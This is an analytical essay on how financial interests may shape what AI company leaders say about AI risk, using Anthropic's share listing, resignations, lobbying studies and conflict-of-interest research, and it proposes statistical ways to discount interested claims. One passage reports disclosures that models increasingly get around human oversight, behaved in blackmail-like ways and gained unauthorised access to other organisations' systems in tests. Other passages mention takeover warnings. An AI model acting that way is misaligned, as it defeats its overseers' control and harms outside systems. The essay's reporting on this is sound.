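A few warnings come with a date. In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Ortutay (2026) reports that Dario Amodei said in September 2026 that a swarm of AI-directed agents might be able to seize the whole internet in six to 12 months. By September 2027 people will know whether this has happened, but if it hasn't, they won't know whether AI could have done it. To test the warning, a researcher would have to replace it with an observable event, such as an AI system defeating the defences of a realistic closed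 network.

The other difficulty is that the same financial stake can lead a speaker to overstate risk to one audience and understate it to another. Suppose coders rate how dangerous a company makes AI sound, from 1 to 7, and its leaders believe the right rating is 5. They make statements that rate 7 to investors, because they want to sound powerful, and 3 to legislators, because they want to avoid regulation. The two ratings average 5, so a study that pooled the statements would find no bias, even though every statement was two points away from what the leaders believed.

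No study of motives can settle how dangerous AI is. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book that warns of human extinction, correctly says that questions about executives' motives "don't bear on the facts about how smart machines would behave". But studying motives can help readers decide how much an executive's word should add to the other evidence, which matters to anyone who can't judge the technical arguments.

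### Four explanations for the same warning

Perhaps companies advertise danger because it makes their products sound powerful. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that extinction warnings can serve this purpose, and Marx (2026) argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that stories of rogue AI agents generate press and impress investors. Anthropic's Mythos is the strongest example supporting this view. Few buyers can check how well a model finds software flaws, so a company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also telling them that the model is good at finding them.

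Advertising is a weaker explanation for warnings about dangers that do not also show a model is capable. A customer who hears that a model may hide its aims has a reason to pay less for it. If the warnings are advertising, we would expect companies to emphasize the harm people could do with their models and say little about models that disobey.

Companies may instead stress danger to win rules that hurt their rivals. Marc Andreessen made this case in a 2023 essay for his investment firm, a16z, using the economists' story of "Baptists and Bootleggers". Baptists supported Prohibition in the United States for moral reasons, while bootleggers profited from selling alcohol illegally. Andreessen was also suspicious of critics paid by universities, think tanks or activist groups to attack AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives reasons to expect this kind of regulatory capture in AI, where the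 technology changes quickly, companies know more than regulators do, and a few companies control most of the resources. If this explanation is right, a large company should support rules with high fixed costs, such as licences, and resist equally protective rules that would mainly burden itself.

Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies that would have to obey new rules, so the essay also fits the opposite explanation, that people play down danger to avoid regulation. The best argument for this explanation is that a strict rule costs a company money now, whereas most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. Anthropic told investors that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Shareholders can't lose more than their shares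 are worth, however large the harm.

Finally, people may believe what they say and have chosen their jobs because of those beliefs. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough, and that most of the early staff came from the AI safety community. The company had a safety team before it had a product. Someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated can just as sincerely choose to work for a chipmaker.

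| Explanation | To investors and customers | To legislators | After the speaker's stake ends | When a statement is costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising power | Stress dangerous skills, especially before raising money | No clear prediction | Warnings fade | Few warnings |
| Winning rules against rivals | No clear prediction | Stress danger and back rules that cost rivals more | Warnings fade | Support for rules stops when they would hurt the speaker |
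| Avoiding rules | Reassure cautious customers | Play danger down | Warnings increase | Few warnings |
| Sincere belief | Same message as elsewhere | Same message as elsewhere | Little change | Warnings continue |

More than one explanation can be true of the same company. A founder may sincerely fear the technology while the sales staff find that fear useful, so a study should try to estimate how much each explanation contributes rather than choose one.

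### One company, several audiences

Anthropic's share listing lets researchers compare what the company tells interviewers, investors and legislators, although a single company can only illustrate the method. Amodei has publicly put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That wording is compatible with almost any probability above zero, including Amodei's.

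Reporters measured the warnings in Anthropic's IPO filing by length, which is a poor measure of alarm. Shareholders can sue a company that leaves out an important risk, so its lawyers have good reason to list everything. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the risk section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 when Meta went public. Ortutay counted 93 pages out of 335, or 28 per cent, compared with 38 of more than 250, or at most 15 per cent, for SpaceX. But Quantinuum's risk section ran to 50,400 words, though the company makes quantum computers.

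Anthropic has disclosed dangers that would make bad advertising. It told investors that models are becoming better at getting around human oversight and that some have behaved in ways resembling blackmail. It also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests, though it found no evidence that they were pursuing goals of their own.

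Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, nonetheless concludes that the company played the danger down "quite a lot", mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating the problem of making AI do what people intend as mostly ordinary engineering. Mills calls the same risk factors the wildest in history. These judgements are compatible because Mills compares the filing with those of other companies, while Mowshowitz compares it with how serious the danger is and how Anthropic usually talks. Neither Mills nor Mowshowitz used blinded coders.

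Filings are always drier than interviews, so a researcher should compare the change in tone with the change at another company:

shift = (A's filing − A's interviews) − (B's filing − B's interviews)

Suppose company A scores 5.5 on the seven-point scale in interviews and 4 in its filing, while company B scores 4 and 3. A's score drops by 1.5 points and B's by 1, so only half a point of A's drop needs an explanation beyond the format. The coders should also compare statements about the same hazard, because a company may discuss extinction in one place and cyberattacks in another.

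In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California bill that required developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The heaviest duties applied only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which included Anthropic and its largest rivals but not small competitors. This is evidence against the simplest charge of regulatory capture, that an established company wanted to burden newcomers. However, Anthropic also said that the bill would formalise what it and other leading companies already did, so the bill would require little change from Anthropic.

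The broadest evidence on lobbying comes from a study by researchers in Edinburgh, Dublin, Delft and Pittsburgh, described in the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. The researchers analysed 100 news stories published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act and the international AI summits in the United Kingdom, South Korea and France. They looked for signs of corporate capture, in which regulation comes to serve companies instead of the public, and found 249 cases that fitted 27 established patterns.

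One of the most common categories was "narrative capture", meaning attempts to influence officials' positions and decisions. The main messages were that regulation stifles innovation and that red tape harms the national interest. Another was "elusion of law", which covers violations and contentious interpretations of competition, privacy, copyright and employment law.

These messages are more consistent with an industry that wants to avoid rules than with one that wants to impose them on rivals. But a company can oppose a law without denying the danger, and a search for signs of capture will not fairly count how often companies asked for stricter rules. News stories also cover only the lobbying that journalists discovered and chose to report. The researchers say they cannot show that attempts at capture caused citizens to lose influence. They did not estimate how much financial interests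 change what people say about risk, and no study seems to have done so.

### Before and after the stake changes

A financial stake cannot have caused a warning that someone gave before acquiring it. In February 2015, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. OpenAI launched ten months later, so he was not advertising its products. This post is only one example, and Altman's emphasis may have changed as OpenAI grew. To find out, a researcher would have to code his statements year by year.

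People who leave AI companies provide another comparison. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, saying that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly (Franzen, 2026, *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and was staying, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). So at least one person still paid by Anthropic agreed with its critic. This is again only an illustration, because colleagues who kept quiet left no statements to compare.

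Resignations are a poor test of whether financial interests shape claims, because people often resign when their beliefs change. Coxon told Axios that he quit because models were becoming harder to monitor while the pressure to win was growing. His louder warnings after leaving might reflect a change in his beliefs rather than the loss of his shares.

A better event is one whose date the speaker did not choose. After an initial public offering, insiders usually have to wait before selling, often for 180 days. If that period applies to Anthropic's staff, many of them will first be able to sell in mid-May 2027. If they are advertising danger to support the share price, their warnings should be strongest shortly before that date and weaken afterwards. If they are hiding danger for the same reason, their reassurances should peak before the date. What sincere speakers say should not change because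 of the date. The researcher should include everyone who becomes free to sell, not only those who do, because the sellers may already have lost faith in the company.

People can also have a financial stake through their employer. In August 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said it was premature and dangerous to study AI welfare, meaning whether AI systems have interests that people should protect. Anthropic had a research programme on the subject. Each position suits the company's business, since Microsoft sells AI as a tool for office work, and Anthropic benefits from a reputation for care and from models that sound advanced.

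That November, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Researchers could compare how Microsoft's executives described Anthropic's position before and after the deal, with executives at a company that made no such investment as a control group. If only Microsoft's executives softened their tone, that would suggest the investment influenced them. Suleyman's dispute with Anthropic can't show this by itself, because the disagreement may be entirely sincere.

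### Warnings around a share sale

In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both published papers calling for a global slowdown in advanced AI. Stan (2026) points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that both companies also released flagship models and filed for stock market listings in the same fortnight. The warnings from Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei followed in September, and Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November.

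Companies that often raise money and often warn about AI risk will sometimes do both at once by coincidence, even if the timing looks suspicious. Suppose a company issues ten major warnings in a year and has three fundraising periods of eight weeks each. Those periods cover 46 per cent of the year, so four or five of the warnings should fall within them by chance. Eight or more would do so only about 3 per cent of the time. The researcher has to fix the length of the periods in advance and exclude statements the company didn't control, such as Coxon's resignation. American securities law also limits how companies may promote themselves during an offering, so a company may be quiet then for legal reasons.

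A company can also call for a slowdown while releasing a new model without being hypocritical, because it may want everyone to slow down but see no benefit in doing so alone. Mowshowitz thinks this is Anthropic's position. The test is whether the company supports a binding rule that would slow its own work as much as its rivals'.

*Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down* (Ingram, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares sold at $83, above an earlier range of $70 to $78. The company's market value was about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day, but had fallen closer to $1 trillion by 28 November. Months of warnings did not frighten investors away, but the sale does not show that the warnings attracted them, because nobody knows what investors would have paid without them.

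Now that Anthropic's shares trade, researchers can measure how a warning about AI risk affects their price. For each warning, they would subtract the day's percentage change in a basket of similar AI shares from the change in Anthropic's. They would have to exclude days on which the company also announced a product. If unrelated news typically moves the difference by 4 percentage points a day, 25 warnings would give a standard error of 4/√25 = 0.8 points. The average effect would then have to be about 2.2 points for the study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

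A rise would support Serazio's and Marx's claim that danger impresses investors, while a fall would make the claim hard to defend for that company. Even a clear rise would show only that warnings pay off financially, not that anyone issues them for that reason.

### Statements that cost the speaker something

A person who doesn't believe a warning may still give it if they expect to gain more than they lose. The more a person loses by giving a warning, the fewer selfish motives can explain it.

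Coxon, who gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving early, told Axios, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Researchers who resigned from Google over safety had worked there for years and presumably kept their shares, so they gave up less money to issue their warnings. However, Coxon also has OpenAI equity, which would gain value if talk of danger makes AI look powerful and lose value if it leads to strict rules. His announcement also drew more than 115 million views, which may help him if he becomes a campaigner. But he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, which someone who only wanted attention would probably have left out.

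Companies can also lose business over a position they take. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused terms that would let the American government use its models for any lawful purpose, because those would include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could seriously damage its reputation and lead customers to delay purchases or go elsewhere. This is good evidence that its leaders object to those uses, at least strongly enough to risk the business, but little evidence of whether they believe AI could cause human extinction. They may also have underestimated the losses, or expected the refusal to attract other customers and recruits.

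People can make some striking statements while giving up almost nothing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Adler co-founded an organisation that sets safety standards for AI companies, and its work will seem more necessary if people distrust those companies. He may be reporting his colleagues' views accurately, but the statement fits his interest and he gave up nothing to make it.

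Statements that cost the speaker money are not a fair sample of opinion about AI. People rarely resign from an AI company to say its products are safe, so researchers who study only resignations will find mostly warnings. They should also look for reassuring statements that could cost the speaker money, for example from someone at a safety charity who risks losing a grant by concluding that a danger is smaller than the charity's donors think. Coders can rate the cost of each statement before they read it, based on how much money the speaker gave up, whether the speaker could foresee the loss, and what the speaker gained in return.

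### Findings that never appear

All these tests use statements that people have made. If companies stop their staff from making some statements, the remaining ones will be biased even if every speaker is honest. Suppose a company's researchers produce 20 alarming findings about risk and 20 reassuring ones, and the company publishes all the reassuring findings but only half of the alarming ones. Outsiders then see 30 findings, a third of them alarming.

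Contracts can keep people quiet. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had told departing employees they could lose shares they had already earned unless they signed an agreement never to disparage the company. Altman replied that he had not known about the threat and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. The company then released most former employees from the agreements. That July an Anthropic co-founder acknowledged similar terms in some of its past severance agreements and said the company would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. Researchers studying former employees should therefore record who was bound by such terms, and when, before taking silence as a sign that they were content.

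Companies can also decide which research to publish. In December 2025, WIRED reported that the economist Tom Cunningham had left OpenAI after telling colleagues that his team faced a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocacy arm. Other people told WIRED that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research on them. A spokesman said that OpenAI had hired a chief economist and broadened its economic research.

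The two accounts differ about motives, but a researcher could count how many of OpenAI's economic papers reported harm before and after the alleged change. The company's list of planned studies would be better evidence because it could reveal studies that were never published, as regulators' files did for antidepressant trials.

Publication review may hold back findings that embarrass a competitor as well as those that embarrass the company. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules and, according to one employee, had stopped research showing that Google's Gemini was less capable or less safe than rival models. A former employee said the company had also blocked a paper about weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because publishing it might look like an attack on a competitor. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocks papers about security weaknesses.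 If both employees are right, a comparison of Google's and OpenAI's published papers would miss unfavourable findings about both companies.

Dismissals can silence the employees who remain. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they had helped investigate a hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The three denied mishandling information. In an open letter quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), they wrote that OpenAI's statements about the case had "made our former colleagues afraid to speak".

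The safety researchers fired by OpenAI accused the company of putting corporate interests before safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI answered that they had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that it had not fired them for raising concerns. Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the internal investigation. For measurement, the effect on colleagues matters more than who was right, because even a justified dismissal may make people afraid to report concerns.

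An anonymous survey could estimate how common such silence is, if its design protects respondents. Each employee privately tosses a coin. Those who get heads answer "yes" regardless of the truth, and those who get tails say honestly whether they have dropped or softened a finding about risk under pressure. Nobody who sees a "yes" can tell whether it is an admission or the result of the coin toss. If 60 per cent of 200 employees say yes, the coin accounts for 50 points, and the estimated true share is (0.60 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 20 per cent. The coin toss makes the estimate less precise, and the 95 per cent interval would run from about 6 to 34 per cent.

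## How much to discount a claim from an interested source

Tests like these take months, but readers often have to decide right away how far to believe a company. One shortcut is to discount a claim because of who made it, but logic textbooks treat this as a fallacy called the circumstantial *ad hominem*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of factory owners whose own studies find that their pollution is within legal limits. The owners' interest does not make the studies wrong.

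In *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, Hitchcock accepts that an interest cannot prove a claim false, but argues that people who mention one rarely reason that way. Hitchcock asked a climate scientist why he had told an audience that nearly all critics of climate predictions had backers with much to lose. The scientist agreed that the point was to make listeners examine the critics' arguments more carefully, which is reasonable. *Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?* distinguishes arguments, which listeners can examine for themselves, from bare statements, which they can judge only by the speaker's credibility.

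### A proof and a press call

OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that an internal model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down. It made the claim on a press call and, according to The Next Web, had not yet published the proof. It later posted a paper and a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. As The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out, anyone can run that check, so nobody has to take the company's word for the mathematics. OpenAI's financial interest is therefore no longer a reason to discount its claim to have a proof.

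*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that a formal proof derives every step from the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The program that checks the proof can itself have bugs, and AI agents have become good at finding them. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, by Lean's creator (de Moura, 2026), describes four additional checkers that now come with Lean, and a single command reruns a proof through all of them.

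A Lean check covers only what is in the code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, show that OpenAI's Lean proof does not match its written one, so the check supports the theorem but not the written argument. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45 per cent of them with Lean code. A sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers without Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which also recommends testing AI-written Lean code before relying on it. Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) argues that believing a result because Lean verified it is basically an appeal to authority. That is true of readers who do not study the proof, but they can rely on strangers who ran the check, including competitors who would like to find a flaw.

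The rest of the announcement depended on OpenAI's word. The company said about 10,000 agents had worked for about 88 hours, at a cost of millions of dollars. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) quotes the company describing the unreleased model as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". The Lean code confirms none of this. Scientific American also reported a complaint by the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster that OpenAI tackled the problem after learning of a method he and Levent Alpöge were using on a related one. OpenAI denies this, and the Lean code cannot settle the dispute. Alpöge works for Anthropic, so there are interests on both sides.

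### The odds rule

A statement is good evidence if the speaker would be much more likely to make it when it is true than when it is false. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, use the ratio of those two probabilities, the likelihood ratio, to measure how informative a statement is. The rule is

odds after = odds before × P(speaker says it, if true) / P(speaker says it, if false)

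Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that an unreleased model is better than anything on sale, which gives odds of 0.30/0.70 ≈ 0.43. A disinterested tester who has seen the model would say it is better 80 per cent of the time if that were true and 20 per cent of the time if it were false. The tester's claim therefore multiplies the odds by 80/20 = 4, to 1.71, and raises the reader's belief to 63 per cent. The model's maker would say the same thing 95 per cent of the time if it were true and 60 per cent of the time if it were false, so the maker's claim multiplies the original odds by only 95/60 ≈ 1.58 and raises the reader's belief from 30 to 40 per cent.

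Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 100 such claims, 30 are true and 70 are false. The maker would assert 28.5 of the true ones and 42 of the false ones, so 28.5 of its 70.5 assertions, or about 40 per cent, would be true.

The table adds some other invented sources, all starting from 30 per cent.

| Source | Says it if true | Says it if false | Ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
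| Disinterested and well informed | 80% | 20% | 4 | 63% |
| Interested and well informed | 95% | 60% | 1.58 | 40% |
| Disinterested but poorly informed | 55% | 45% | 1.22 | 34% |
| Interested, but outsiders can soon check | 95% | 10% | 9.5 | 80% |

The maker's claim still raises belief a little, and more than a claim from a disinterested person who knows almost nothing. If the maker would say the same thing whether or not it was true, the ratio would be 1 and belief would stay at 30 per cent. "They would say that anyway" is a reason to ignore a claim, not to believe the opposite. Belief should fall only if the speaker is more likely to make the claim when it is false than when it is true.

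An interested speaker's silence can be more informative than their praise. If the company says nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.05/0.40, and belief in the claim drops from 30 to 5 per cent. This assumes that the company knows the answer and is free to announce it. Readers can reason the same way when a company leaves a standard benchmark out of a launch.

The last row shows why the discount should depend on the source's risk of being caught. *Does Conflict of Interest Lead to Biased Coverage?* (DellaVigna and Hermle, 2014) looked for bias in reviews of films from studios affiliated with the reviewer's own media company. It found no systematic evidence of bias and attributed this to the outlets' concern for their reputation in a competitive industry. Similarly, a benchmark score that rivals can reproduce within a week should be discounted less than one from a private test.

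### Statements against interest

Suppose the company instead says that its new model is no better than the old one at real work. It might say this only 40 per cent of the time if it were true, and perhaps 2 per cent of the time if it were false. The ratio is 20, so a reader who first thought the claim 30 per cent likely to be true should now think it about 90 per cent likely, compared with 63 per cent after the neutral tester's statement. For this reason, the unflattering figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI's performance on their own research work deserve extra weight.

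The calculation assumes that the admission hurts the company. If the admission also makes the company look honest or wins it favourable rules, the company might make it 20 per cent of the time when it was false. The ratio then falls to 2, and belief rises to only 46 per cent. Warnings about dangerous models are difficult to use as evidence because nobody has established whether such warnings cost a company money or bring it in.

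### Correcting a number

When a claim is a numerical estimate, the reader can subtract the expected bias and add the uncertainty about it:

corrected effect = reported effect − estimated bias

corrected standard error = √(reported standard error² + standard error of the bias²)

Suppose the seller of an AI tool reports that it raises productivity by 0.60 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.15. Earlier comparisons suggest that sellers' studies overstate such effects by 0.25, with a standard error of 0.20. The corrected effect is 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35, and its standard error is √(0.15² + 0.20²) = 0.25. The correction changes the 95 per cent interval from 0.31 to 0.89 into −0.14 to 0.84, so the tool may not help.

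A much bigger trial by the same seller would not change this conclusion much. Even with no sampling error, the corrected standard error would still be 0.20, because more participants don't reduce uncertainty about the bias. An independent trial would help more. It might find an effect of 0.20 with a standard error of 0.20. If each result is weighted by 1 divided by its squared standard error, as is usual, the average of the two trials would be 0.26 using the seller's corrected result and 0.46 using the uncorrected one.

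Estimating the bias requires comparing interested and disinterested studies of the same question. *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2025) cites an example about quantitative easing, in which central banks buy bonds to support the economy. Papers with central-bank authors put its peak effect on output at 0.28 on a standardised scale, compared with 0.11 in other papers. If nothing else differs between the two groups, the difference of 0.17 is the bias.

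That bias could be a fixed amount or a proportion. Suppose a new central-bank paper reports an effect of 0.50. If the bias is fixed, subtracting 0.17 leaves 0.33, but if it is proportional, multiplying by 0.11/0.28 leaves 0.20. Researchers with enough pairs of studies can check whether the gap grows with the size of the effect.

For AI, there is almost no data for estimating this bias. Comparing four sellers' results on coding tools with twelve others would give a bias estimate with a standard error of at least 0.27, which would raise the corrected standard error in the example to at least 0.31. Assuming zero bias because nobody has measured it is also a guess, and usually a poor one.

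Without a bias estimate, the reader can work backwards from the decision. A firm that would buy the tool for any effect above 0.20 can ask whether a bias of 0.40 is plausible. In the odds example, the maker's claim should raise belief above 50 per cent only if the maker would make it in fewer than 41 per cent of the cases where it was false. Judging whether a figure is above or below such a threshold is often easier than estimating the figure exactly.

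The reader can also borrow an estimate from a similar field and widen its standard error, or test the source on questions with known answers. *Common sense reasoning about credibility*, by Hu and Ho, models a listener who must judge a source's expertise and intentions while trying to learn the truth, and who can do so rationally only by starting from some shared knowledge. Rerunning a company's last five published benchmarks would provide that starting point.

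Whichever method readers choose, they should not discount the same fault twice. If they have already corrected a seller's study for using a weak comparison product, they have removed part of the average sponsor bias, and subtracting the full average as well would discount the study too much.

### How much people discount

Barrios and colleagues surveyed leading economists, ordinary academic economists and a representative sample of 1,500 American adults. Each person read nine short descriptions of research findings and rated how much they believed them. They then read a randomly chosen disclosure of a conflict of interest, such as a consulting fee, and said how it changed their trust. On average, the conflict cut trust by 28 per cent. That figure depends on the researchers' decision to count "somewhat" less trust as a 20 per cent cut and "seriously" less as a 50 per cent cut.

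They argue that the 28 per cent understates the full discount, because respondents who knew that many papers have conflicts had already lowered their initial ratings. If *r* is the cut in trust and *λ* the share of papers that readers expect to be conflicted, the full discount is

*r* / (1 − *λ*(1 − *r*)) = 0.28 / (1 − 0.39 × 0.72) ≈ 0.39

The 0.39 for *λ* is the share of *American Economic Review* papers from 2019 to 2023 with a potential conflict of interest. The answer is also 0.39, but this is a coincidence.

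Barrios and colleagues conclude that a conflicted paper is worth 61 per cent of an otherwise identical one without the conflict. The figure is easy to misread because it compares readers' final beliefs, not how much each paper changed them. If a clean paper raises a reader's belief from 50 to 94 per cent and a conflicted one leaves it at 50, the conflicted paper is still worth 53 per cent of the clean one by this measure (0.50/0.94).

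The discounts vary greatly with the kind of conflict.

| Conflict | Cut in trust | Full discount |
|---|---|---|
| Company that supplied the data can review the paper before release | 52% | 58% |
| Author of a paper on executive pay is seeking a board seat | 42% | 47% |
| Consulting fee from a company with a stake | 40% | 41% |
| $400,000 for testifying for a private company | 36% | 37% |
| Research grant from a company with a stake | 34% | 35% |
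| $400,000 for testifying for the US Department of Justice | 21% | 22% |
| Private data that others cannot obtain | 20% | 24% |
| Earlier book defending the same conclusion | 12% | 13% |

The size of the payment made little difference. A $10,000 consulting fee cut trust by 37 per cent, and a $1 million fee cut it by 44 per cent. Control over the results mattered more. Trust rose by 12 per cent when the company supplying the data had waived its right to review the paper. If readers judge AI research the same way, an outside evaluator who needs a company's approval to publish would lose more trust than one who takes its money.

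Economists were also more forgiving of conflicts in their own field. When a study of a trading strategy was by someone who had received $1 million in consulting fees, trust fell by 15 per cent among financial economists and by 36 per cent among economists who study industries and competition. In a case about a supermarket merger, trust fell by 39 per cent among financial economists and by 23 per cent among the other group. AI researchers may be similarly lenient with one another.

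Respondents gave little credit for findings against an author's interest. Economists trusted a tax study only 4 per cent more when it contradicted the author's own book. Trust in a study that used a ride-sharing company's private data fell by 13 per cent even when the results were bad for the industry, about half as much as when they were favourable. The odds rule would often justify more trust in findings that go against the source's interest.

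### Doctors and invented drugs

Kesselheim and colleagues had given doctors a more realistic task in 2012. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* explains that 269 American internists each read three summaries of trials of invented drugs. The trials varied in rigour, and each summary named a drug company, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) or no funder. The doctors recognised the more rigorous trials, but they found company-funded trials less credible at the same level of rigour. They were half as willing to prescribe a drug after a company-funded trial as after an NIH-funded one, according to BioCentury's *NEJM editor* (2012).

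Two European experiments found a much smaller discount. Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, showed 395 Dutch psychiatrists a summary of a trial of an invented antipsychotic. Its average credibility on a ten-point scale was 4.64 with company funding disclosed and 4.76 without, a difference that chance could explain. The psychiatrists strongly agreed (8 out of 10 on average) that a drug company can influence a study's results, but they did not apply that belief to the trial they were shown. They rated a negative result 0.81 points more credible than a positive one.

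In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014) showed 354 French general practitioners summaries of real company-funded trials, drawn from a set of 75. Disclosing both the funding and the authors' conflicts lowered the doctors' confidence by an estimated 0.4 points out of 10, with an interval from a 1.3-point fall to a 0.4-point rise. The study could reliably detect only a large effect.

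Much of the contrast may come from whether participants knew what the study was about. *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (NEJM, 2012) notes that Kesselheim's doctors knew that the trials were invented and that the study was about funding. Barrios and colleagues also told people the purpose of their survey, but the Dutch and French doctors did not know the purpose of the studies they were in. People may discount heavily when someone draws their attention to a conflict and hardly at all in ordinary reading. Barrios and colleagues looked for such an effect by checking whether answers changed as the survey went on, and found no significant change. But everyone knew the purpose from the first question, so this check could easily have missed the effect.

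People's behaviour also suggests small discounts. Barrios and colleagues found no significant difference in citations between conflicted and other papers in two economics journals. They also cite a study in which disclosing industry ties made a medical article 7 to 16.5 per cent less likely to appear in a list of recommended research for family doctors.

### Too much or too little

Jeffrey Drazen, then editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, thought that the doctors in Kesselheim's study had discounted company-funded trials too much and should judge a trial by its design. Kesselheim and colleagues also wanted rigour to matter more than funding, according to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012). Worst Pills, Best Pills called Drazen's editorial "disappointing and troubling" given the industry's record. The Incidental Economist takes a middle position. Readers cannot see withheld data, unpublished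 trials or ghostwriting, so if these are more common in company research, some discount for company funding is rational, but nobody knows exactly how large it should be.

The model that Barrios and colleagues use can give a rough answer. Suppose a clean study finds a positive result 80 per cent of the time if an effect is real and 5 per cent if it is not. Let *u* be the share of negative results that a conflict of interest turns into positive ones. Then

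P(positive result, if the effect is real) = 0.80 + 0.20*u*

P(positive result, if it is not) = 0.05 + 0.95*u*

and the odds rule gives the reader's belief. From a starting point of 50 per cent, a positive result from a clean study raises it to 94.

We can estimate *u* for medicine from the 53 articles on sponsorship that Barrios and colleagues pooled. If half of independent studies are positive, their figures imply that about 56 per cent of sponsored randomised trials are positive, and about 96 per cent of sponsored observational studies, in which researchers do not assign the treatment. That makes *u* about 0.12 for trials and 0.91 for observational studies. A positive sponsored trial should then raise belief from 50 to 83 per cent, but a positive sponsored observational study should raise it only to 52 per cent.

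A single discount for all sponsored research would therefore be far too harsh on trials or far too lenient on observational studies. Even the doctors' halved willingness to prescribe is not clearly excessive, because a doctor who wants to be 90 per cent sure would prescribe after the independent trial but not after the sponsored one. Most company claims about AI come from tests the company designed itself without a registered protocol, so the company has at least as much freedom as a researcher running an observational study.

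Barrios and colleagues tested their respondents' judgement against the central-bank papers. If *u* is 0.5, a rational reader should cut trust by 16 per cent, close to the 14.5 per cent cut that people made in a comparable case. But all the central-bank papers reported a significant effect on output, which means *u* must be 1 in the model. The rational cut is then 26 per cent, so people may have discounted too little.

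One paper suggests using its survey estimates as a first benchmark for discounting papers with conflicts of interest in literature reviews, court cases and promotions. That would be circular, since the survey's 39 per cent figure measures how suspicious people are, not how biased the papers are.

Distrusting every claim from an interested source equally wastes information, especially about AI, where companies often hold the only data. It also gives a company less reason to pay for a rigorous, preregistered test if readers will distrust the result as much as a slide in a sales pitch.

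Independent researchers also lose credibility when readers cannot tell who has a conflict. In the central-bank example, with 60 per cent of papers conflicted and *u* equal to 1, a reader who did not know the authors' ties would place 68 per cent belief in every positive paper, compared with 94 per cent in one known to be independent. Independent researchers can declare that they have no ties, but readers may not believe them. In the survey, 78 per cent of economists answered with a plain "yes" when asked whether their own past disclosures had been adequate, but 2 per cent did so when asked about academic economists in general.

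## Disclosure rules and stronger safeguards

Journals, conferences and governments have relied mostly on disclosure to deal with conflicts of interest. If every author declared every financial tie, readers could at least tell which papers were independent. But a disclosure rule can also change what the conflicted person says, and experiments suggest the change is sometimes for the worse.

### What disclosure does

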